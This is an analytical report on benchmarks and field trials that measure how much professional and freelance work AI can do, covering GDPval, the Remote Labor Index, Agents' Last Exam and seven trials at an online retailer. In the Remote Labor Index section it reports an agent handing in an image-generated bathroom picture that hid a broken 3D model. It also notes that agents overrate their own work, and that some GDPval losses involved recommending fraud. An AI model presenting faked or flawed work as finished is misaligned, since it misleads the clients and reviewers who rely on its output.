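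Even with perfect ratings, 13 tasks chosen for variety could not represent six occupations, let alone the economy. In the OECD's 2021 volume, David Dorsey and Scott Oppler had proposed a broader sample, with one occupation from each of the 23 job families in O*NET. Experts would judge whether AI could answer the questions in each occupation's certification exam. At about 160 questions per exam, this would take nearly 3,700 judgements, while covering every occupation in the database would take about 160,000. But one occupation per family can't show how much results vary within the family. Dorsey and Oppler also warn that exam questions are so specific that the answers reveal little about other occupations, so they would add ratings of broader activities and skills.

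The OECD has since moved from tasks to general abilities. In June 2025 it released nine AI Capability Indicators, developed with more than 50 outside experts, that rate AI on five-level scales. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* compares these ratings with the requirements of occupations and finds that AI is closest to meeting those of administrative work and routine information processing. This method covers far more occupations than 13 exam tasks could, but it depends on inferring performance at work from separate abilities. As Elliott's chapter points out, an AI can have every ability a task needs and still fail to combine them.

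## GDPval: professional tasks from 44 occupations

GDPval is a benchmark of 1,320 tasks, 30 from each of 44 occupations, that OpenAI released in September 2025. AI systems do the tasks, and people from the relevant occupation compare the results with a human professional's work. The OECD's experts, by contrast, had to imagine how an AI would do a task.

### How OpenAI chose the tasks

OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, health care, finance and government. It then chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay, up to five per sector. It had GPT-4o label every task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not, and counted an occupation as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by O*NET's ratings.

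Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Because OpenAI ranked occupations within sectors, the list includes concierges and private detectives as well as software developers, lawyers and registered nurses. General and operations managers earn $477 billion in total and concierges $1.8 billion, but each occupation has the same number of tasks, so the score isn't weighted by money, whereas Mann's test would be.

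The task writers had an average of 14 years' experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. They based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files, and a deliverable, which is the finished document, spreadsheet, drawing or recording. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, partly to check that someone else in the occupation could do it with the information provided. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks openly, five per occupation, and its launch results come from these. The median open task takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100.

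Experts chose these tasks, a sampling method the National Research Council distrusted in the military tests. Experts rated the open tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for being representative. But the *GDPval* paper reports that the open tasks cover only 208 of 1,470 O*NET task statements, and those 208 are not a random sample. Even five randomly drawn tasks would reveal little about one occupation, since the 95% confidence interval for the AI's score could extend 44 percentage points either way. For all 220 tasks together, it would extend at most seven points either way.

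GDPval omits a lot of paid work. Its nine sectors don't include construction, transport or restaurants, and it has no manual work from the sectors it does cover. Nurses are in the sample, but only for their computer work. OpenAI also left out tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Its automatic screening flagged requests that looked like five minutes' work, so GDPval probably has few of the small tasks that take up much of an office day.

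### One task from brief to verdict

*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a web page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, includes the full text of one open task, for an audio and video technician working with a touring band. Before each show, the venue needs a stage plot, a one-page diagram of where everything goes.

The brief describes five musicians and their equipment. The drummer needs a microphone for singing and, instead of an earpiece, a floor speaker at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays an accordion, which needs its own box to connect to the sound system. The stage plot has to be a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for the equipment, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

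A human expert has already made a plot, and the AI makes its own from the same brief. Another technician then receives the brief and both unlabelled plots, picks the better one or calls a tie, and explains the choice. At launch, OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about a year of full-time work.

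The grader has to look closely, because "stage right" means the performers' right, which is on the left of this page. An AI that confused the two could draw an attractive diagram that led the crew to set up the stage in mirror image. If the grader noticed, the AI would lose the comparison, but that loss would count the same as a loss due to ugly fonts.

Graders could sometimes guess which file came from the AI. OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't alter the style or content. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until OpenAI changed the instructions.

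### Scores in 2025 and 2026

When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was the best model and won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin had expected about 10%, they say in *Evaluating GDPVal, OpenAI's Eval for Economic Value*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors. They remained sceptical of the 47.6% and raised their estimate only to 25–30%.

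Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. When OpenAI told it to inspect its documents before handing them in, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Scores were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Seven months later, the scores were far higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, reports scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results table doesn't identify the graders. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch page from September 2026, cover many other tests of professional work but include no GDPval score.

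All these percentages count a tie as a success. The public leaderboard also has a stricter measure that counts only wins, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If two equally good professionals competed and graders called 20% of the comparisons ties, each would win or tie 60% of the time, so a score of 50% would be a little below parity. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is well above parity, since it would mean equality only if about 70% of the comparisons were ties.

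Experts often disagreed about which deliverable was better, whereas the military's examiners, who used checklists, had rarely disagreed. Two experts grading the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Choosing at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time.

Disagreement between graders pulls scores towards 50%. Suppose that one deliverable in each pair really is better and that each grader independently picks it 82% of the time, so two graders would agree 71% of the time. An AI that did better work on 30% of tasks would then score 37%, and one that did better work on 90% would score 76%. Using more graders doesn't correct this, because the score averages their verdicts instead of taking a majority vote on each task. The launch scores may therefore overstate how well AI did, and the 2026 scores may understate it.

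### Automated versions

Because human grading is slow, OpenAI also trained an AI grader for the open tasks. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. However, it was less reliable when grading strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it is based on GPT-5 and AI models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

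GDPval-AA uses the same 220 tasks but compares AI systems with each other. Each system can search the web and take up to 250 steps, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. An AI judge, drawn from a panel of three, then compares two systems' deliverables without knowing which system made which. The verdicts are used to calculate Elo ratings, like those of chess players. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, but two other models were within ten points, less than the margin of error of about 26.

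Those ratings can't show whether AI is better than people, because the scale is fixed to another AI model. In an earlier version, from June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 and rated GPT-5.5 at 1531. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 531 points means winning more than 95% of comparisons, compared with the 84.9% in OpenAI's table. The two tests differ in several ways, but the gap may be because AI judges rate AI work more favorably than human experts do.

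The automated version may also reward polish. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA and took about half as many steps per task. On the company's test of longer office projects, Astra's overall score and the quality of its analysis improved, but its presentation got worse.

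### Time and cost with a human reviewer

GPT-5 finished the open tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, at about 1/474 of the cost. But those figures leave out checking. In the simplest of OpenAI's more realistic scenarios, a professional reviews the AI's output and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the AI's time, R the time for review, H the time the professional needs to do the task, and w the chance that the output is good enough. OpenAI uses the AI's win rate for w, which for GPT-5 is 39% in its cost analysis. The average task takes a professional 404 minutes, and review takes 109. GPT-5's own time works out at about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is therefore:

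4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. The AI's output costs about $0.76, review costs $86, and doing the task by hand costs $361. By the same formula, using AI lowers the expected cost per task to about $307.

The professional can also ask the AI to try again, up to *n* times, before taking over:

Expected time = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) ÷ w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

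The first part is the time for one attempt and its review, multiplied by the expected number of attempts. The second is the time to do the task by hand, multiplied by the chance that every attempt fails. With two attempts, using GPT-5 reduces the total to about 333 minutes. With no limit on attempts, the formula simplifies to (M + R) ÷ w, which gives 291 minutes and saves 28% of the professional's time.

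The table gives the *GDPval* paper's results as speed and cost improvement ratios, relative to a professional working without AI. A ratio below 1 means the work is slower or more expensive with the AI.

| Model | Win rate | Speed: no review | Speed: one attempt | Speed: unlimited attempts | Cost: no review | Cost: one attempt | Cost: unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
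| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-4o was the fastest and cheapest of the four models, but using it took the professional longer than working alone because so much of its work needed redoing. At GPT-5's speed, an AI must succeed on more than about 28% of tasks to save any time. This threshold is the model's time plus the professional's review time, divided by the time the professional would take to do the task alone.

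Even if the AI never failed, somebody would also still have to spend 109 minutes checking each result, so the work would go only 3.6 times faster. With a success rate of 84.9%, equal to GPT-5.5's score, and the other numbers unchanged, it would go about 2.3 times faster. To get near a 90-fold speedup, an employer would have to make review vastly faster or stop reviewing.

OpenAI acknowledges that the calculation is biased against the AI in some ways. It leaves out the time people spend checking each other's work, assumes that the professional's own work is always satisfactory, and ignores that a second attempt with better instructions would probably go better than the first. But it also assumes, in the AI's favor, that the reviewer always knows which results to reject, which is doubtful when experts agree only 71% of the time. The task length is uncertain too, because the cost analysis uses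 an average of 404 minutes per task while another table in the paper gives 9.5 hours for the open tasks. With the longer time, one attempt with GPT-5 would be about 1.24 times faster instead of 1.12.

### How serious the failures were

Using the win rate for w also treats every loss as unusable work, which is too harsh. OpenAI had other experts rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. They judged about 48% acceptable but weaker than the human version, and in 23% of the losses they preferred GPT-5's version. They rated the remaining 29% or so bad or catastrophic.

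If a professional redid only the bad and catastrophic results, about 18% of all tasks, the expected time would fall to 185 minutes, which is 2.2 times faster than working without AI. With GPT-5, accepting usable results instead of requiring them to be as good as an expert's would therefore save about as much time as raising the success rate to 84.9%.

About 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, catastrophic losses made up a little under 2% of all tasks. The true rate of catastrophic errors may be higher, because the experts rated only the losses, and a deliverable can win a comparison despite a dangerous error. Benzell and Fradkin presume that people make such errors much less often, but OpenAI didn't rate the human deliverables for them.

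OpenAI's cost formula leaves out the damage from catastrophic errors. If no one reviewed its work, GPT-5 would save about $360 per task, but roughly one task in 55 would end in catastrophe. The savings would disappear if the average catastrophe cost more than about $20,000, even if bad but non-catastrophic results cost nothing. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost that much, while a wrong stage plot probably wouldn't.

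### Missing context and meetings

The graders considered 89% of the open tasks well specified, but work often comes with much vaguer instructions. OpenAI shortened the briefs to 42% of their original length, for example by leaving out where to find data in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

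However, the model couldn't ask questions about a vague brief, as a person would and an AI agent might. In real work it would also normally get comments on a draft, but GDPval allows only one attempt. The full briefs therefore make the test easier than real work, while the lack of questions and feedback makes it harder, and OpenAI's experiment can't show which effect is larger.

Fradkin has a more basic objection, which the podcast calls the "meeting problem". He argues that much knowledge work consists of coordinating people, building agreement and making decisions, and that AI can't yet take over those functions even if it can write the reports and presentations. GDPval's stage plot task, for example, starts after somebody has learned from the two singers that they like floor speakers as well as their earpieces. It ends before anybody has to settle with the band who goes without if a venue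 doesn't have enough speakers.

OpenAI concedes much of this, saying that communication between people is outside the test's scope and calling the tasks "a limited, initial cut of knowledge work". It plans more interactive versions. A later benchmark, CoworkerBench, directly tests work among colleagues.

The objection is weaker for editors and mechanical engineers. They deliver finished documents and drawings, so GDPval covers a large part of what their clients pay for, although AI has scored far lower on whole freelance projects. The objection is strongest for general and operations managers, whose combined earnings are the highest of any occupation in the sample and who probably spend much of their time getting other people to agree.

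## The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects. Clients had already paid people to do most of them. An AI agent gets the brief and files and has to deliver the finished work, such as an animated advertisement or a playable web game. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, released the index in October 2025.

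The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few were much larger, so the averages are 28.9 hours and $633.

### Collecting and filtering the projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) starts with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and excludes about a third. It leaves out work that needs physical labour, a team or conversation with the client, such as tutoring, project management and customer service. It also leaves out search engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear, and desktop software, because graders would view everything in a web browser.

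The researchers then hired freelancers in the remaining categories and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They also collected some projects from elsewhere online, with the creators' permission. The 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, supplied 550 projects. After several rounds of review for missing information, private data and files the grading platform couldn't display, 240 projects in 23 categories remained.

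The researchers also excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. The Navy's panels had objected to tasks that nearly everyone did well for a similar reason. This exclusion makes sense in a benchmark for tracking progress, but it makes the score underestimate how much freelance work AI can do. If writing made up 10% of the work and AI did 80% of it acceptably, a score of 15.8% would rise to about 22%. Leaving out work with clients and teams may instead make the score an overestimate. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that even an AI that scored 100% might do worse than people at the work they excluded.

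### What counts as a pass

One public project is to redesign an apartment. The client provides a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The freelancer has to produce three bathroom designs, each with realistic images, a materials board and a 3D model, as well as six furniture layouts. The chosen layout also needs plans for the lighting, toilet, electrical equipment and floor finishes. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the freelancer's time as 22 hours.

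Three graders compare the AI's version of each project with the freelancer's and vote on whether the AI's version passes. The AI's version passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. If the freelancer's version has minor flaws, the AI's is allowed similar ones. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Graders know which version is the freelancer's, and their training covers typical faults in AI work, so they may be harsher than GDPval's graders, who saw unlabelled files.

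Graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the grading was reliable because nearly every project failed. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every pass and found no wrongly failed projects in a random sample of 50. But a sample that size could still miss an error rate of up to 5.8%, so if the reported score was 2.5%, the true score could have been as high as 8%.

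### The rise to 15.8%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 passed 1.7%. Across the agents tested, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mostly sound editing, reports, simple interactive charts, and images such as logos. The six projects Manus passed were also cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so its score would fall to 1.2% if projects were weighted by price, as jobs are in Mann's test.

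In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model at the time. Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 21%. Opus 4.8's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, but Fable 5's 18-project lead over Opus 4.8 probably isn't.

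Fable 5's score also appeared as 16.1%, for example in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, because testing was interrupted. The model was available for only three days in June before Anthropic suspended access in response to a US government order. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, this left the testers with results for only 218 projects. Passing 35 of those 218 gives 16.1%, and passing 38 of all 240 gives 15.8%, so the testers probably finished the other 22 after access returned on 1 July, with three passing.

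Fable 5 was still first on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard in late July. No score for a newer model seems to have appeared since, although Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have come out.

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, asks in *Import AI 464* what will happen to online employment when the score reaches 80%. Clark expects AI to gain useful abilities faster than people find work it can't do. The index can track AI's gains but not how quickly freelancers move to new kinds of work, because its projects stay the same.

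### How much came from the setup

The testers changed the setup as well as the model between October and July. In the original tests, the computer-use agent had a default limit of one hour per project. Across all the agents, an attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30. Brand and Burnham thought the original setup probably understated what the models could do, partly because the computers came with little of the relevant software.

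By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a Linux computer with over 30 professional programs, and tools for clicking and typing in them. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent acted as a critic. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for revision until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. It found that the critic improved the results but doesn't say by how much.

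The scores of Anthropic's models show how the two kinds of change overlapped:

| Model | Setup | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | More software and a longer time limit | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's Claude Cowork software | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 setup, $50 budget | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 setup, $150 budget | 15.8% |

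The leaderboard doesn't include a test of Opus 4.6 in the July setup, which would separate the two effects. The clearest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which used the same agent software and the same kind of critic. Most of the near-doubling between them probably came from the model. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it also costs more to run, and the testers set both budgets so that few projects would reach the limit. The doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is much harder to interpret, since the new setup could account for all of it.

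An employer may not care about the distinction, because it would buy the model and the setup together, and an AI critic adds no human supervision. The distinction matters more for forecasts, because going from one hour to 24 may have produced a one-time gain by removing an obstacle that was holding the scores down.

The larger budgets also make failure more expensive. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with the average freelance price of $633. The real figure must be lower, since most projects didn't reach the limit, but it doesn't include the time a client would spend finding the one acceptable result in six.

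Mazeika and colleagues propose measuring savings by autoflation, the percentage by which the total price of all the projects falls if AI does each one it can do acceptably for less than a freelancer. Suppose there are two projects, priced at $200 and $800, and AI can do only the cheaper one, for $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $810, so autoflation is 19%. The calculation also ignores the cost of any failed AI attempts at the $800 project.

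### The automated judge and the faked picture

Human grading is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set the threshold so that the judge passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the human graders' 3.3%. When they tried it on two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

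The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help developers compare versions of an agent. But although its total was right for old models, it may have passed the wrong projects, and the size of its errors could change with the work.

GPT-5.5's attempt at the apartment project shows how a judge could go wrong. Its picture of the redesigned bathroom looked good but came from an image generator. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. To discover this, the judge would have to open the model in the right program and inspect it, and current agents are weak at operating such software.

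Better-looking failures are a problem for human graders too. In 2025, graders took 11.4 minutes on average and were told to stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expected grading to take longer as AI work improved. These failures can also harm a client more than crude ones, because the client would notice a corrupted file at once but might not notice a faked picture until construction begins.

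### Longer projects were not harder

Some researchers summarise an AI's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. That is roughly true in programming, but in the July results the models' success rates were about the same or slightly higher on projects that took freelancers longer.

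The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that other features of a project matter more than how long it would take a person. Models still can't transcribe music, which can be quick work for a professional, but they take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. A single time horizon for all remote work would therefore be misleading.

The evidence is fairly weak, because Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects, which varied in length, and the hours are the freelancers' own estimates. Length could also matter within each field without affecting the overall results, if the longest projects are in fields that suit AI. On GDPval, scores did fall as tasks got longer.

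### Why GDPval scores were so much higher

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Models can also rank differently on the two benchmarks. Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks, scored Opus 4.8 at 84.5% and Fable 5 at 78.6% on GDPval's open tasks, but Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

The difference in fields probably explains most of the gap. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, with deliverables that are typically office documents. The index leaves out most writing and includes a lot of video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture, which need different files and software. Photoshop, for example, doesn't run on the Linux computers that the agents used, so they had to use a free alternative. In some of the early tests, agents relied on a separate AI model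 to generate video, and their work suffered if that model garbled the words on screen.

The July results don't support Brand and Burnham's suggestion in February that the index's scores were low partly because its projects were longer.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter from late 2025, argues that GDPval's detailed instructions help AI, while the freelance briefs are less explicit. But Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained everything needed, and Brand and Burnham consider the two benchmarks similarly self-contained. The apartment brief, for example, specifies the file formats.

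The apartment brief has many parts, and one bad part can make the whole project unacceptable. Suppose there are ten parts and the AI does each one acceptably 85% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten will be acceptable about 20% of the time. An AI could therefore do most of the tasks in a project well and still rarely deliver an acceptable project.

The pass rules also differ, though their effect is harder to judge. A project on the index needs two votes out of three to pass, and in 2025 the researchers also rechecked every pass, which could only lower the scores. But the index's standard, whether a client would accept the work, isn't always stricter than GDPval's, which is whether the work is as good as a professional's. Only about 18% of GPT-5's results on GDPval were bad or catastrophic, so it would have scored roughly 82% there if results only had to be acceptable. The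 acceptability standard therefore can't be the main reason GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the index.

Neither score translates directly into a percentage of human ability. On GDPval, a score a little above 50% means parity with humans. The index uses the original freelancer's work as the standard, but nobody has reported how often a second freelancer would meet it. If a second freelancer would do so 70% of the time, an AI would need to score only 70% to match a typical freelancer.

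### Agents' Last Exam

A third benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), uses computer programs instead of human graders. The project, led by the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 tasks with the help of more than 250 experts. The experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The tasks cover 55 fields of digital work. By the researchers' count, GDPval covers 16 of these fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. However, the classification is their own, and they built the benchmark to cover all 55 fields.

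For most tasks, a program compares the agent's files with a hidden correct answer. Tasks often have a minimum condition, such as a machine tool's path not hitting anything, and an agent that fails it scores zero, however good the rest of its work is. AI judges score the few outputs that programs can't, such as video, by answering narrow yes-or-no questions.

This makes grading cheaper to repeat but limits which tasks qualify. Sun and colleagues would reject a request to design a role-playing game because the result can't be checked objectively, but they would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. Freelance clients often want something that doesn't exist yet, so the Remote Labor Index covers that kind of work better.

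| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 1,490 |
| Source | Experts' tasks based on their work | Mostly freelancers' past projects | Experts' past projects |
| Grading | Experts compare unlabelled files | Trained graders compare with the freelancer's version | Mostly programs |
| Pass rule | At least as good as a professional's work | A reasonable client would accept it | Full marks |
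| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% (Mercor) | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The last column comes from a public set of 152 tasks, on which the two models score almost the same. No agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. One group of 55 tasks covers every field, but it has only about one task per field, so it is a weak measure of performance in any particular field.

Newer models do much better. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, with full marks on 45.9% of tasks. Opus 5.5 got full marks on 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra on 42.6%. The new version uses a different set of 122 tasks, so the rise since GPT-5.5 isn't an exact measure of progress. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon's average score was 77.4%, which might matter more to an employer who could easily repair unfinished work. The 45.9% is more relevant to an employer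 who needs files that are ready to use.

Sun and colleagues also ran the same models in different agent software. GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five programs, while pass rates for different models in the same software ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%. Overall, the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of software. This makes it more likely that better models produced much of the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, although its testers had also added a critic and allowed far more time and money.

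## Seven trials inside one online retailer

*Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven randomised trials at a large online retailer. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the retailer added generative AI to seven parts of its business and tested each addition in a separate trial. It used its customers' spending as the measure, whereas GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rely on graders to judge finished files.

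The paper doesn't name the retailer, which connects mostly small sellers with buyers in more than 100 countries. One of the five authors works there. The AI models date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect sizes are out of date. The design is still useful because the same technical team introduced AI into several kinds of work at one firm, and five of the seven trials share an outcome measure.

### The seven uses

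The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Use of AI | Randomised units | What the comparison group received | Length | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before purchase | 44,614 customers | An automatic notice that no service was available | Two months | +16.3% (5.0 to 27.5) |
| Rewritten search terms | 1.8 million customers | Older translation software | Nine days in each of three languages | +2.9% (0.1 to 5.7) |
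| Product descriptions | 4.8 million customers | The human-written description, if there was one | One week in each of five languages | +2.1% (0.4 to 3.7) |
| Marketing messages sent to phones | 13.7 million customers | Messages written by staff | About a month, but the analysis covers one day | +1.6% (−4.8 to 8.0) |
| Titles for Google advertisements | 1.2 million products | The sellers' own titles | Twelve days | −4.5% (−12.5 to 3.4) |
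| Contesting chargebacks | About 30,000 customers | Outsourced workers, if the seller took no action | Two months | No sales data; success rate up 15% |
| Translation of live chats | About 200,000 customers | Staff in the Philippines writing in English | One month | No sales data; satisfaction up 5.2% |

In a chargeback, a customer disputes a card payment to get the money back, and the seller can contest the claim with evidence such as delivery records. For chargebacks and live chats, Fang and colleagues had only the retailer's estimates, with no tests of statistical significance.

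The trial probably underestimates the effect of AI-written marketing messages because the retailer, as a precaution, sent them to only about 40% of the customers in the AI group. If it chose that 40% at random, the estimated gain among customers who received the messages would be about 4%, though still too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### An AI compared with nobody

The chatbot trial showed by far the largest gain, and its comparison group received no help. The retailer kept its few human agents for problems after purchase, so a customer who asked about a product before buying normally got the automatic notice. Customers in the comparison group spent an average of $1.69 during the trial, compared with $1.96 for those who got the chatbot.

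A third group got human agents and spent about $1.89. Human service therefore raised sales by roughly 12% over no service, although the margin of error is wide. The retailer could have expected about three-quarters of the chatbot's gain from having people answer the questions. An AI half as useful as the staff would still have raised sales by about 6%, and a report of that trial could have called it a success.

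Compared directly with human agents, the chatbot's lead was 3.7%, with a confidence interval from 6% worse to 14% better. Fang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot matched human service. That is a reasonable best guess, but the paper sets no margin for non-inferiority. The chatbot would pass with a margin of 10% and fail with one of 5%. (A fourth group, whose chatbot could hand unresolved questions to a person, spent 25% more than customers with no service.)

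The retailer was still right to use the 16.3% figure, because it had no spare agents and its realistic alternative was the notice. Assessing economic generality, however, requires the comparison with human agents.

In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) shows how much a result can depend on what the AI is compared with. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to different kinds of sales chat. An AI sales agent called Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% over having no agent. On the 20 sites that already had human chat staff, 11.26% of people who chatted with Javo bought or booked, as did 11.20% of those who chatted with a person.

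Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and nobody independent reviewed the trial's statistics. One result also looks odd. Javo brought in 16.9% more revenue per visitor than a chat agent based on GPT-5.2, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent did about 6% worse than having no chat agent. That could be true if the agent annoyed customers, but someone outside the company should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the result.

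### Weak comparators in the other trials

The other comparison groups received something, but often not much. Nearly half of the products that the retailer sold itself had little or no written description. The AI's text appeared above any human text instead of replacing it, so the trial could not show which was better. In the English-language part of the trial, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original description was under 50 words, and by an estimated 0.03% for products with longer descriptions. The AI seems to have helped mainly by filling gaps.

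The search trial covered Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the retailer chose because its existing software handled them badly. That software translated each search into English without accounting for what the customer meant. Because the 2.9% gain was measured against weak software in three languages, it is little evidence of how the AI would compare with good software or how much it would help in Spanish.

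In the marketing trial, the AI did replace human writing, but its main advantage was volume. Staff had spent several hours a month writing a few dozen messages, so many customers received the same ones. The AI produced about 2.7 million different messages, compared with roughly 2,000 in the human group. To find out whether the AI wrote better messages, the retailer would have had to limit it to a similar number.

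The three to five outsourced workers who contested chargebacks were also stretched, and they handled most cases with standard templates. In the live chats, the AI assisted human agents rather than replacing them. The trial did not include agents who speak the customer's language, who cost about three times as much as those in the Philippines, so it shows that translation helps but not that it can substitute for a native speaker.

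The trial of advertisement titles came closest to a direct comparison between an AI and people on the same task, and the AI did worse. Google users saw advertisements with AI-written titles 7.7% less often than those with human-written titles, and clicked on them 10.3% less. In one title, for cycling sunglasses, the AI dropped the words "New Arrival", which sellers use to attract attention. Fang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the model, which the retailer had not trained for online advertising. They also suggest that Google may give less prominence to AI-written titles. A better model might well have outperformed people, but the retailer would not have discovered the problem by comparing AI titles with no titles.

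### Sales as a common measure

Money makes it possible to compare a chatbot with a search engine. The chatbot's percentage gain was more than five times as large, but people search much more often than they ask questions. To allow for this, Fang and colleagues multiply each gain per customer by the number of times the trial period fits into a year:

- Search terms: $0.065 × 40.6 = $2.63 a year
- Chatbot: $0.274 × 6 = $1.64 a year
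- Product descriptions: $0.0104 × 52.1 = $0.54 a year
- Marketing messages: between $0.15 and $0.37 a year, depending on whether the calculation adjusts for the 40% exposure

By this measure, search is worth more than the chatbot. Fang and colleagues estimate the total at $4.63 to $5.18 per customer. The lower figure comes from comparing the chatbot with human agents.

The total depends on some generous assumptions. It is for a customer who asks a pre-purchase question every two months, searches in every nine-day period and looks at one of the relevant products every week. Many customers probably do less. It also assumes that the four gains add up, although almost nobody was in more than one trial. The total leaves out the advertisement titles, whose estimated effect was negative, and it measures revenue rather than profit because Fang and colleagues had no figures for the full cost of building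 and running the AI.

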